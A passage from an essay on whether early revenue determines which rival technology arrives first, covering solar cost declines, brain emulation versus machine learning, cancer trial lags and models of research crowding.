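Kavlak and colleagues credit policies that created demand with about 60 percent of the overall reduction in the cost of solar modules. They count the reductions from economies of scale and learning by doing, plus half of the reduction from research, assuming that companies paid for half of the research and did so because they had a market. If private research achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the share would still be roughly a third.

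The 60 percent share credited to demand policies is probably too high for the years before 2001, when many buyers wanted solar cells for calculators or oil rig lights and had no subsidy. Those years dominate the total because they account for $25 of the $28 saved per watt. For 2001 to 2012 alone, the same calculation credits demand policies with about 75 percent, and most buyers then depended on subsidies. The savings in this later period also mattered most for competing with coal and gas. At $4 a watt, solar electricity cost too much for almost anyone with a grid connection, but at $1 it was beginning to compete in sunny places.

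Kavlak and colleagues estimate that general technical progress contributed at most 23 percent, counting everything that might have come from other industries, such as better saws and cheaper silicon. This makes Gietelink Oldenziel's suspicion seem weak, particularly since governments also paid for much of the research. Such accounting cannot show what companies would have done without subsidies, but the 1980s give some indication. When American support fell away, the oil companies lost money and eventually sold their solar businesses, and solar remained a product for places without a grid connection.

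His claim about purpose is better supported. Satellite builders wanted reliable power, and Japan wanted to depend less on imported oil. Concern for the environment became a major reason to buy panels only later, when the price had already fallen by more than 90%. German voters supported the last stage of a development that the space programme, the oil shocks and the chip industry had begun.

Another participant in the discussion took a middle position, arguing that deliberately developing a cleaner substitute can work but is a less efficient use of effort than regulating the harmful technology or limiting its damage. Gietelink Oldenziel preferred building more fission plants, which France had shown can supply most of a country's electricity, or cooling the planet directly, which nobody has tried on a large scale. Germany's $200 billion was a high price for the electricity it bought, but a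 much better bargain if it brought cheap panels to the rest of the world even a few years sooner.

Nemet thinks earlier support could have saved far more time. In Hear This Idea's interview *Greg Nemet on Technological Change and How Solar Became Cheap*, he suggests that a real push might have recovered about half of 35 lost years and made solar cheap 15 or 20 years ago. That may be optimistic, because money spent in the 1980s would have had less to build on. Panel makers still relied on wafers rejected by the chip industry, and nobody yet sold the automated machines later used in Chinese factories.

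## Brain emulation and machine learning

Early makers of solar cells bought silicon that the chip industry had rejected. The researchers who built modern machine learning got a similar bargain, because gamers had already paid for the development of the chips they needed. Researchers working on whole brain emulation, a rival route to the same goal, found fewer such bargains.

Brain emulation and machine learning are two approaches to building a computer that can do almost any mental work a person can. Machine learning programs learn from a large set of examples, as the translation networks did. An emulation would copy a particular brain by scanning it in detail and running a computer model built from the scan. Machine learning is far ahead, since its programs write software and prove new theorems, while nobody has convincingly emulated a worm.

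### The three parts of an emulation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides brain emulation into scanning a brain, translating the scans into a model, and running the model, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes for an online discussion of the book.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how to scan a brain with an electron microscope. Technicians fix a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so each point in the image should cover 10 to 20 nanometres. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, the images of one human brain would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives. The method destroys the brain, so nobody can check afterwards how its cells behaved.

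Translation starts with software that follows each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct its mistakes, a job called proofreading. The resulting map shows which neurons connect, but not how each one responds to its inputs. Researchers have to estimate those responses from recordings of living brains.

To run the model, a computer needs an equation for each neuron. One of the simplest treats the neuron's voltage V as leaking back to a resting level V₀ while inputs push it up:

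τ × dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I,

where I is the strength of the input in millivolts and τ sets the speed of the leak. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back. Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds and the threshold is 20 millivolts above rest. A steady input of 15 never makes the neuron fire, because V levels off at 15. An input of 25 makes it fire every 20 × ln(25/5) = 32 milliseconds, or about 31 times a second. In an emulation each firing changes the input to thousands of other neurons, and the model also needs rules for how connections change as the brain learns.

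Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from mere imitation with the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

### Why part of a brain is hard to sell

Nearly achieving brain emulation, like nearly achieving fusion, is worth little. A brain scan that is nine tenths complete can't do nine tenths of a person's work. A comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compares emulation to picking the lock on a building that holds another civilisation's advanced technology. Getting better at picking the lock yields nothing until the door opens.

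Emulation research has by-products. Neuroscientists use the wiring maps, but they mostly pay with grants from the same funders that support the mapping. Drug companies might test treatments on a digital brain, though probably not until there is a reliable model of a mammal's brain. Brain implants are closer to an ordinary product. Neuralink's implant lets paralysed people control a computer using 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in a human brain. A company can greatly improve the cursor control without learning how the other neurons work.

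Nobody seems to have estimated the market carefully. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* lists a study of potential market sizes, costing about $100,000, among the projects a donor could still fund.

### The case for emulation first

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, then both at Oxford, published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which treated brain emulation as an engineering project. They did not know how much biological detail an emulation would need, so their estimates of the computing power for one human brain ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, as Zanichelli and colleagues report. If computers double in speed every two years, going from the lower figure to the higher would take about a century.

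The economist Robin Hanson argued at length in *The Age of Em* (2016) that brain emulation would probably come before any other kind of human-level AI. A company can run old software on a new machine by writing an emulator for the old machine, without understanding the software. Emulating a brain would similarly avoid the need to understand thought. Hanson had also asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in twenty years, and they typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. At that rate, writing software with human ability would take two to four centuries, while he thought emulation might take about a century.

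AI researchers disagreed about emulation. In a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, 46 percent of respondents at conferences on general AI named it as one of the approaches likely to contribute most to human-level AI, while none of the most-cited AI researchers who answered did.

Hanson was largely right about software that people write by hand, as the history of rule-based translation also suggests. But machine learning turned out to have the advantage he saw in emulation, since people can train a network on pictures of cats without understanding how people recognise a cat.

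### Worms, flies and mice

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Working models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete since 1986 | Basic movement |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete for both sexes | Feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2 percent, partly proofread | Pieces of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth, barely proofread | Full size, with guessed wiring |

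A wiring map leaves much about the worm's nervous system unexplained. Four decades after the first map, the best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons at once. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a crawling worm swings its head too fast for software to track the cells. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to switch on single neurons and watched which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different paths from those expected from the map, because neurons also influence one another through chemicals that spread outside the mapped connections.

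Fly research has moved faster. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a complete map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Google and the Janelia research campus had worked on it for a decade. In March 2026 an American startup connected an earlier model of the female fly's brain to a simulated body with 87 joints. The virtual fly finds food by taste, stops to clean its antennae, and eats.

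Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the limits of its simulated fly. The team set by hand how strongly certain brain signals affect the body. Separate programs, trained to copy real flies, move the legs. The fly's vision has little effect on what it does, and the model leaves out learning, hunger and hormones. Even so, the company plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*.

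The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm mapped to roughly $100 in recent work on small animals. A billion dollars would pay for a map of a mouse brain at about $10 per neuron, but a human brain would require a cost of one cent per neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that a mouse map would cost $200–300 million for the images and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Google has since developed a tracing program that cuts proofreading about 80-fold. If it does as well on a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost between $90 million and $260 million.

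A map is only part of an emulation. Schons's optimistic estimate is about $1 billion for a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human one by the late 2040s. He allows that each could cost ten times as much, and that the mouse could take another ten years and the human another 20 to 50. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals. They would not be copies of any one of them, so strictly speaking they would fall short of the goal.

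Brain emulation is a tiny field for a project of this size. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, or at most 5,000 counting neighbouring fields. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* puts worldwide funding for all basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. That looks low, because the American government's BRAIN Initiative alone once had $680 million a year. Stanford's review of emerging technologies reports that the initiative's budget fell to $402 million in 2024 and by another $81 million in 2025. Whatever the true total for neuroscience, emulation gets only a small part of it.

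Patrons continue to fund new projects. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a plan by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fly map, to use the same imaging in other areas of biology. A Stanford group wants to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on five years of new data, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts that this is feasible or useful.

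Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to brain emulation. Schons estimates that, with the simplest neuron models, simulating a mouse brain would take about 20 of today's graphics chips and a human brain about 20,000. Individual AI companies already own several times that many. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a network with as many neurons as a human brain on 14,000 chips. Simulating five minutes took about ten hours. The researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's head, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many connections as a real one has. Neuron models this simple cannot form lasting memories, and more detailed ones would need more chips.

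### Who paid for machine learning

For most of its history, machine learning also depended on patrons. Governments and a few large companies funded research on neural networks from the 1950s on, with long periods of neglect. Neural networks earned some early revenue in the 1990s, after Bell Laboratories developed a system that read handwritten amounts on cheques. Its developers estimated that it eventually read more than a tenth of all American cheques. But that was a small business, and most AI researchers still preferred other methods.

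Machine learning got its decisive help from people who wanted better-looking games. A game has to work out the colours of millions of pixels many times a second, using the same arithmetic for each, so graphics chips contain many small processors that work at the same time. Training a neural network is also mostly simple arithmetic that a computer can do in parallel. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released software that made it much easier to use its graphics chips for other calculations.

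Five years later, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a network to recognise objects in photographs. Training took less than a week on two gaming cards, which sold for about $500 each. In that year's main contest, the network's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15 percent of the pictures, compared with 26 percent for the best rival. Gamers had paid for the chips, much as motorists had paid for the engines the Wrights needed. Their money doesn't count as an intermediate payoff, because a graphics card for games is not an early version of a thinking machine.

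Large revenues from machine learning itself came soon afterwards. Google and other internet companies used neural networks to recognise speech, rank search results and choose advertisements, and a small improvement in any of these was worth a great deal to a company with a billion users. These companies could therefore pay researchers far more than universities did, and they funded work with no immediate product, including the transformer. Since late 2022 chatbots have brought in money directly. At every stage of this route after 2012, companies had something to sell, and work on one product usually helped with the next.

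### Machines built only for AI

Earlier attempts to build computers especially for AI went badly. Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent about $400 million over ten years on machines that would draw logical conclusions quickly. The engineers built the machines, but hardly anyone wanted to buy them. In the United States, Symbolics and its competitors sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers then used. By the late 1980s ordinary workstations could run Lisp about as well for much less money, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed.

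Suppose a special machine is ten times as fast as an ordinary one at the same price. If ordinary computers double in speed every two years, they catch up in less than seven years, and designing the next special machine may take half of that. Its maker also has fewer customers to share the cost. A $50 million design adds $10,000 to the price of each machine if the company sells 5,000, but only $10 if it sells 5 million. (The Fifth Generation project had a second problem, which was that logical rules were a poor way to produce intelligence on any machine.)

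Specialised chips can succeed once the demand exists. In 2013 Google's engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need twice as many computers. Google designed its own chip for neural networks and had it running in its data centres by 2015. It already had the users, so it could be sure of using the chips.

Brain emulation may need specialized hardware more than machine learning did. A simulated brain constantly sends small messages between neurons, and chips are idle much of the time while they wait for data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years peak computing speed has tripled, while memory has become only 1.6 times as fast and the links between chips 1.4 times as fast. Over ten years, computing speed therefore grows 243-fold, memory speed about 10-fold and link speed about 5-fold. The chips that AI companies pay for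 therefore help emulation less than their peak speed implies. Some experimental chips imitate the brain by doing work only when a neuron fires. Intel's Hala Point system, which uses such chips and has no mass market, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, just over 1 percent of the number in a human brain.

### Would money have been enough?

Money better explains why machine learning's lead grew so quickly after 2012 than how the field got ahead. The Toronto group was small, and its most important equipment cost about $1,000. It could test an idea in a week, much as the Wrights could with their wind tunnel. By comparison, Schons estimates that the best combined record of wiring and activity in a single young zebrafish cost more than $10 million. Work on the record began in 2019, and proofreading was still going on in 2026.

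Brain emulation has had one large funder, the European Union. In 2013 it launched the Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years and the early ambition of simulating a human brain. The project never came close to that goal. Its leading simulation group, the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, had begun in 2005, before anyone had large wiring maps, so its software estimated the connections by joining neurons whose branches came close together. By 2024 the group had modelled 36 cubic millimetres of rat brain, with 4.2 million neurons, and the activity in parts of the model resembled that of a living brain. But many different settings can produce the same activity, so the resemblance doesn't show that the model works like the original. The Human Brain Project is only a partial test of what funding could achieve for emulation, because much of the money went to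 other research and little of it to scanning.

A better-planned programme would have started with scanning and with small animals. A patron who gave $500 million a year from 2008, the year of the roadmap, would have given $9 billion by 2026. At current estimates, that is far more than a fly and a mouse would cost together, but less than a human brain would. The methods available in 2008 were much worse, however. Researchers did not report a cheaper way of scanning, which swells the tissue until the connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope, until 2015, though more money might well have produced it sooner.

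Tracing neurons would have been harder to speed up. In the largest sample of human brain, experts needed more than 3.5 hours to correct the tracing of each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. Only software that is very good at interpreting images can avoid this work, and such software comes from machine learning. Emulation therefore depended on machine learning, its competitor, for an essential tool that also had many other buyers. Google's advertising revenue helped pay for the fly map.

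The rules of learning are probably the hardest part of brain emulation. Measuring in full detail how a connection changes over a day would require scanning it twice, but a scan at that resolution kills the animal. Microscopes can image living neurons, but only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres in a mouse, and they have recorded at most about a million of its 70 million neurons at once. An emulation with the wrong learning rules might behave normally for a few minutes and then gradually stop resembling the original.

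More money would have solved some of these problems. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend working out the rules neurons follow in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can switch individual neurons on and off and record most of the brain. If neurons in larger brains follow similar rules, much of that knowledge would transfer. If the field had been generously funded since 2008, it would probably have a good fly emulation by now, and quite possibly a complete map of the mouse brain. It still seems very unlikely that a human emulation would have arrived before today's AI.

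### The coupling to brain-inspired AI

Some people concerned about AI have wanted emulation to arrive first because they think it would be safer. An emulated person might have human values, and people have long experience of how human minds behave. *Superintelligence 27*, from the same series of discussion notes, summarises Bostrom's doubts. Humans are often not very nice, and preserving a person's values may require a more accurate emulation than preserving their ability to do a job. In that case, emulations that do the job well but don't keep the person's values would come first.

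Bostrom's larger worry was *technology coupling*, the tendency of progress on one technology to bring another with it. Long before anyone can copy a whole person, brain research may reveal a general method the brain uses, such as a way of learning from very few examples. Engineers could build that method into an AI system without scanning anyone. This brain-inspired AI, often called neuromorphic AI, might not have human values, and its makers might understand it poorly. It would also sell immediately. The most valuable early product of emulation research could therefore be the kind of AI its supporters hoped to avoid, and some people take this as a reason not to fund the research.

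Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, emulation 5 percent and brain-inspired AI 15 percent. Funding emulation then lowers the risk only if it is more likely to lead to emulation than to brain-inspired AI. But emulated people would probably develop AI themselves, which Bostrom calls a second transition. If that adds 4 points to emulation's risk, emulation's advantage over ordinary AI shrinks from 5 points to 1, and funding it lowers the risk only if emulation is more than five times as likely to result as brain-inspired AI.

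Brain research has contributed to machine learning before. The Toronto network's layered design goes back to studies of vision in cats that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began in the late 1950s. Since then AI has improved mainly through more data, more computing power and better engineering, and has borrowed little from brain research. A discovery about the brain could still speed up progress in machine learning, but that progress no longer depends on one.

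The same lead weakens the case for promoting emulation as a safer alternative. *Superintelligence 27* lists several conditions that favour promoting it, including that emulation and AI are likely to arrive at about the same time. Schons took up the subject because he hoped that emulation would make AI safer. He writes that he is now less certain, given how fast AI is moving, and argues for emulation mainly as a tool for studying the brain.

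## What the cases share, and what larger datasets add

The seven cases show no simple pattern. Machine learning has had plenty to sell and has stayed ahead of brain emulation, but Waymo beat Tesla to driverless taxis with almost nothing to sell. Solar cells and nuclear reactors count as one case but have separate rows because they had different buyers and rivals.

| Capability | Rival routes | Early revenue | Main patrons | Transfer | Which came first | Does another definition change the answer? |
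|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An airline that lives on fares | Airship, aeroplane | Airship: some fares | German public, armed forces, US Post Office | Partial | Aeroplane, about 1936 | Yes. Airships first carried a person under power |
| Translation as good as a professional's | Hand-written rules, learning from text | Rules: steady from about 1970 | IBM, ARPA, Google | Low | Learning from text, 2025, for some languages | Yes. Rules first gave readers the gist |
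| A fusion plant with electricity to sell | Straight to power, other products first | Small: isotopes, radiation tests, magnets | Governments, investors | Low for isotopes, high for magnets | Nobody yet | Yes. A government laser passed break-even in 2022 |
| Preventing haemophilia bleeds without frequent infusions | Better drugs, gene therapy | Drugs: large throughout | Public funders, charities, investors | Low | Drugs, 2017 | Yes. Only gene therapy works in one dose |
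| A taxi with nobody at the wheel | Driver assistance, full autonomy from the start | Assistance: large | Alphabet | Disputed | Full autonomy, 2020 | Perhaps. Nobody yet sells a cheap car that drives itself almost anywhere |
| Solar power as cheap as coal power | No close rival | Satellites, oil rigs, calculators, subsidised roofs | Several governments | High, except for calculators | Solar cells, in sunny places from about 2012 | Only the date |
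| A standard design for nuclear power stations | Light water, other coolants and moderators | Light water: naval orders | US government | High | Light water | Yes. A graphite reactor first supplied a grid, in 1954 |
| Software that can do most mental work | Machine learning, brain emulation | Machine learning: little before 2012, huge since | Governments, internet companies | High | Machine learning is far ahead | Only if the goal is to copy a particular person, which nobody has done |

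Six of these rows describe a race with a winner or a clear leader. The route with more early revenue came first in three (haemophilia drugs, light-water reactors and machine learning) and lost in the other three, so early revenue predicted the outcome no better than chance. The three successes are also doubtful evidence for revenue. The company behind the winning haemophilia drug had made its money elsewhere, the US Navy was as much a patron of light-water reactors as a customer, and machine learning was ahead before it earned much.

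The score also depends heavily on the definitions, which could be chosen to give early revenue as many as five of the six races or as few as one. Airships and hand-written rules were both first to an easier version of the goal, as one would expect, because a product that sells early is usually an easier version of something. The early seller therefore has a good chance of being first if the easier version is all that anyone needs.

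### Four candidate rules

The cases suggest some conditions under which revenue might matter more or less. None of them fits every case.

Early revenue may matter most where costs fall as makers produce more. Solar cells fit this rule best, since each new group of buyers paid for larger factories, which made cheaper panels. But solar power had no close rival here, so its history shows that buyers can speed up a technology but not whether they can change which one arrives first. The rule fails for American nuclear power, which became more expensive with experience, and for driverless taxis, where the company that built cars by the million came second. It barely applies to translation, because an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing under any method.

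Revenue might also matter least where experiments are cheap and what's missing is an idea. The Wrights' wind tunnel and the Toronto group's image recognition network both fit, and IBM's translation program was cheap by the standards of a large company. But Waymo and the developers of gene therapy also succeeded without early sales, and their experiments were extremely expensive. So although cheap experiments make revenue unnecessary, expensive fields don't necessarily need it. The rule is also hard to use in advance, because people may not know that they lack an idea, as when Langley thought he mainly needed a better engine.

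Patrons can replace revenue, as they did for fission, gene therapy and Waymo. Elsewhere, they failed in two ways. Some backed a poor plan, as Langley's patrons did, as the Canadian government did when it supported hand-written translation rules, and as the European Union did when it tried to simulate a brain. Others withdrew early, as Congress did from fusion and most backers did from driverless cars. *Conglomerates, Liquidity Shocks, and Innovation-Led Growth* (2025) models why a parent company might withdraw. In the model, every firm would earn more in the long run from long-term projects, and a parent with enough cash funds them. When cash runs short, the parent closes some firms and pushes others into projects that pay sooner. Ford and General Motors did much the same when they moved engineers to driver assistance, although neither had run out of money.

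The remaining possible explanation is that a route can borrow components from an industry that already has paying customers. Aeroplanes borrowed from car makers, solar cells from chip makers, and machine learning from makers of graphics cards. Fusion is an exception, because no other industry needs a wall that can survive years of bombardment by fusion neutrons. A component that anyone can buy may also help competing routes equally. Tesla and Waymo had access to much the same computers, so borrowing cannot explain which of them came first. Borrowing affects the order only when one route gains more from the component than another, as the aeroplane did from lighter engines.

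These conditions are better at explaining how a route survives without customers than at predicting which route will win. Seven histories are also too few to test four rules, particularly when the rules came from those same histories.

### Cancer trials and the length of the wait

Medical research offers hundreds of comparisons instead of seven. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) measured how investment in cancer drugs is affected by the *commercialisation lag*, the wait between an invention and its first sale. For a cancer drug, this lag depends largely on how long patients live, because the company usually has to show that the drug helps them live longer. A trial can produce a result quickly if most patients die within a year, but it can take more than ten years if most live that long.

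Two trials of prostate cancer treatments show the difference. A private company sponsored one in men whose cancer had spread to other parts of the body, and it took 3 years. The US National Cancer Institute funded the other, in men with early, localised cancer, and it took 18 years.

Everybody would like a useful drug sooner, so a long lag makes a project less attractive to society as well as to a company. Budish and colleagues argue that companies mind the delay more than society should, for two reasons. Managers may be too impatient. And companies normally patent a drug before its trials begin, so a long trial uses up the patent, which lasts 20 years. For a company that is exactly as patient as society, the share of the drug's useful life that falls under the patent is

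1 − δ^(T − L),

where T is the length of the patent, L the lag, and δ the weight given to each year compared with the year before. (A δ below 1 allows for interest and for the chance that something better replaces the drug.) With δ at 0.95, a drug with a 3-year lag spends 58 percent of its useful life under patent. With an 18-year lag, the share is 10 percent. If the company also discounts each year by an extra 5 percent out of impatience, the shares fall to 36 and 4 percent. The long project was already about six times worse for the company by this measure, and impatience makes it almost ten times worse.

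To test the idea, they matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with records of how long patients survived. The number of trials falls steeply as survival improves:

| Aim of the trial | Five-year survival | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Treat cancer that has come back | Very poor | 17,679 |
| Treat cancer that has spread widely | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Treat cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
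| Treat localised cancer | About 70% | 6,083 |
| Prevent cancer | Does not apply | About 500 |

Adjusting for the years of life lost to each stage of cancer barely changes the pattern. But it could also arise because dying patients are willing to pay more for treatment, or because scientists have fewer promising ideas for early cancers.

Blood cancers help test why early cancers attract few trials. Regulators accept blood counts and similar measurements as surrogate endpoints, which stand in for the result that matters, so a company can show that a leukaemia drug works without waiting to see how long patients live. Trials of blood cancers become, if anything, more common as survival improves. If weak demand or difficult science explained the shortage of trials for early cancers, trials of blood cancers should also become less common as survival improves.

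Among cancers with the lowest survival, where the shortcut saves hardly any time, blood cancers and other cancers have similar numbers of trials. If blood cancers attracted extra trials because they were easier to study, they should do so at every level of survival, including this one. This makes the result much more convincing. From the same comparison, Budish and colleagues roughly estimate that cutting the lag by one year raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent.

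Data on who sponsored the trials suggest that companies respond to delay more strongly than public funders do. When five-year survival is 10 percentage points higher, there are about 9 percent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 percent fewer privately funded ones. Public money paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. However, the registry names a sponsor for only about half of all trials. Public funders may also concentrate on long trials because companies avoid them. In that case companies would still be neglecting long trials, but the two groups' attitudes to delay would differ less than these figures suggest.

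The six drugs that American regulators had approved for preventing cancer fit the same explanation, because each had either public funding for its main trials or a surrogate endpoint. The vaccines against cervical cancer, for example, were approved because they prevented infection with the virus that causes it, so nobody had to wait decades to see whether they prevented the cancer.

### What 890,000 years of life can and cannot show

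Budish and colleagues then estimated how many years of life were lost because of the long lags. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for comparable other cancers. If the others had improved as much, their five-year survival in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. In their data, going from no chance of surviving five years to certainty adds 8.1 years of life, so the missing improvement amounts to 8.1 × 0.132, or about 1.07 years per patient. Over all Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003, that comes to about 890,000 years of life.

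The estimate is rough, as they acknowledge. Valuing a year of life at $100,000 puts the loss at $89 billion, but the statistical margin runs from $7 billion to $172 billion. They also assume that other cancers would have responded to research as well as blood cancers did. The figure measures the whole loss from delay, including the benefit of finishing trials sooner, which everybody would gain even if companies were perfectly patient. The part due to companies' bias against long projects must therefore be smaller.

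In the invented race between routes A and B, B's budget grew because its early products sold. The cancer data are good evidence for this important step in the argument, that investment follows early returns. They also suggest that the extra investment produced results, since patients with blood cancers lived longer.

But the study does not compare two routes to the same capability. Preventing a cancer and treating its last stage are different goals, and a company can succeed at one without affecting who reaches the other. Trial length alone would also have determined much of the order. If equal numbers of companies had started 3-year and 18-year trials on the same day, the short trials would still have finished 15 years earlier. Underinvestment in the long trials widens that gap, but nobody has measured by how much.

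The wait became shorter for heart disease drugs. The Framingham Heart Study, a long public study in the United States, found that high blood pressure and cholesterol make heart disease more likely. Regulators later accepted lower blood pressure or cholesterol as evidence that a drug works, and companies brought many such drugs to market. Other researchers doubt whether those drugs would have arrived if regulators hadn't accepted this evidence. No single company had much reason to pay for the original study, because its competitors would have benefited too.

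### Crowds on the quick projects

The cancer study leaves out competition between companies, which gives them another reason to prefer quick projects, as the earlier example of a vaccine and a drug shows. New research projects on Covid in the first half of 2020 roughly fit the model in that example. Bryan and colleagues found that vaccines made up 46 percent of new projects before 11 March, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and 19 percent afterwards. Inexperienced newcomers account for only part of this drop. Among companies that had worked on both vaccines and drugs for infectious diseases, the share choosing vaccines fell from 76 to 51 percent.

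Vaccines' share fell because projects to reuse existing drugs multiplied, while companies kept starting vaccine projects at about the same rate as before the declaration. The larger market therefore seems to have added quick projects without taking many companies away from vaccines. In the model, it should have drawn far more companies to vaccines.

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows that crowding can occur even when inventors receive the full value of what they invent. A version of its simplest example has two researchers and two problems, worth 30 and 15. A researcher working alone solves either problem with probability 3/8. Two researchers on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2, since they partly duplicate each other's work.

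If they split up, the expected value of their work is 3/8 × (30 + 15), or about 16.9. If both work on the larger problem, it is 1/2 × 30 = 15. Society should want them to split up, but neither has a reason to move, because sharing the larger problem gives each an expected 7.5, while working alone on the smaller one gives 5.6.

Moving the second researcher to the larger problem raises the chance of solving it only from 37.5 to 50 percent, while the chance of solving the smaller one falls from 37.5 percent to zero. Crowding may therefore affect the order of arrival mostly by drawing researchers away from the rival technology, and may do little to speed up the favoured one. This would help explain how a field can attract a lot of money without moving much faster.

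In the full model, a problem can be popular because its solution is valuable or because it is easy, and too many researchers choose it in either case. With one plausible spread of values, a better allocation of researchers would produce about 20 percent more value than the market does. Losses can be much larger when researchers move on to new problems over time, because competitors rush to solve the best problems and ignore what those problems would be worth later. Nobody has checked these calculations against a real field.

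Patents do not solve this problem, because they reward the solution to a question and nobody owns the question itself. Bryan and Lemus reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. According to an earlier summary of their paper, printed on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), patents and prizes may even leave society worse off than having no policy. Bryan and Lemus also identify an opposite effect, in which companies sometimes choose projects that are too difficult because they can keep more of the value of a difficult invention. So the search for profit favours the quick route in most of these models, but not always.

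### A million components without prices

The models are about where researchers go. M'Hamdi and Jeong's catalogue study comes closer to testing whether commercial activity predicts technical progress. Data on the products for sale did not improve their forecasts of advances in electronic components.

Adding twenty measures to four facts about the past record of the best products made the forecasts slightly worse. The main score is the chance that a forecast ranks a year with an advance above a year without one, so guessing scores 0.5. Forecasts with the added measures scored about 0.04 lower on average and did worse in 15 of the 19 years tested. They were also overconfident. When they gave an advance a 20 to 30 percent chance, one followed only 11 percent of the time.

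This is still weak evidence against early revenue. The catalogues lack prices and sales figures, so a part that sold ten million units counts the same as one that sold ten. Advances were rare, with 262 in nearly 2,400 forecasts, and a statistical model with twenty extra inputs can easily fit accidental patterns in so few events. The study also follows only products that companies offered for sale, so it does not capture a laboratory's progress toward an advance.

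M'Hamdi and Jeong examined 29 of the capabilities in detail and found that, for the typical capability, only 1.5 percent of products reached at least about three quarters of the best performance so far. Most parts on the market perform well below the best available, probably because ordinary parts are good enough for most buyers and redesigning equipment is expensive. If revenue follows the same pattern, much of it comes from products that do little to advance the capability, but only sales figures could confirm that.

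### Famous cases and promising technologies

People remember the seven cases because something dramatic happened, so they are not a random sample. Except for fusion, everyone who writes about them also knows how they ended. A made-up example shows how selecting cases this way can mislead. Suppose that 500 routes have early customers and 500 have none, and that a tenth of each group succeeds. Suppose also that historians remember all 100 successes, but only some of the failures. They remember one in ten of the failures that had customers, because those left behind products and company accounts, and one in fifty of the failures that had none.

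Historians then know of 50 successes and 45 failures with early customers, and 50 successes and 9 failures without them. Early revenue made no difference, but the success rates appear to be 53 percent with it and 85 percent without it. The Wrights are probably an example of this bias. Many other people spent their own money on flying machines that never flew, and few of them are well known.

*Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) covers 13 technologies that became much cheaper or better before anyone produced them commercially. Deliberate research led to these improvements through new materials, changes in the manufacturing process and smaller features. This is good evidence that a technology can improve quickly without sales. But Funk and Magee picked technologies that had improved, so their study can't be used to estimate how often this happens, or how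 many technologies stood still for lack of customers.

Cause and effect can also run the other way, because promising technologies attract money, as aeroplanes did in the First World War and gene therapy did in 2018. If batteries were easier to get right than fuel cells, they would have sold earlier and reached the family car earlier even if the sales had not helped them get there.

The best way to separate the effect of sales from that of a technology's prospects is to find buyers who were not influenced by those prospects. Gamers bought graphics cards to play games, not because they expected neural networks to succeed, and regulators did not accept blood counts in order to favour leukaemia research. War provides a larger test, since governments order weapons because they are fighting, not because the weapons are getting cheaper. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald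 and Farmer, 2022) used a very large dataset on military production in the Second World War and found that production experience and technical progress from elsewhere both lowered costs, by roughly similar amounts.

Orders therefore cause some of the improvement, at least in manufacturing. But the wartime buyers were governments that needed weapons urgently and cared little about price, so they were closer to patrons than to ordinary customers. They also mostly bought weapons that somebody already knew how to make.

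## Using payoffs to change the order in which technologies arrive

Wartime governments ordered weapons because they needed them, and the orders also made weapons cheaper. A government or charity could instead order a protective technology solely to make it cheaper, and keep buying until it was ready, ideally before the danger it protects against arrives.

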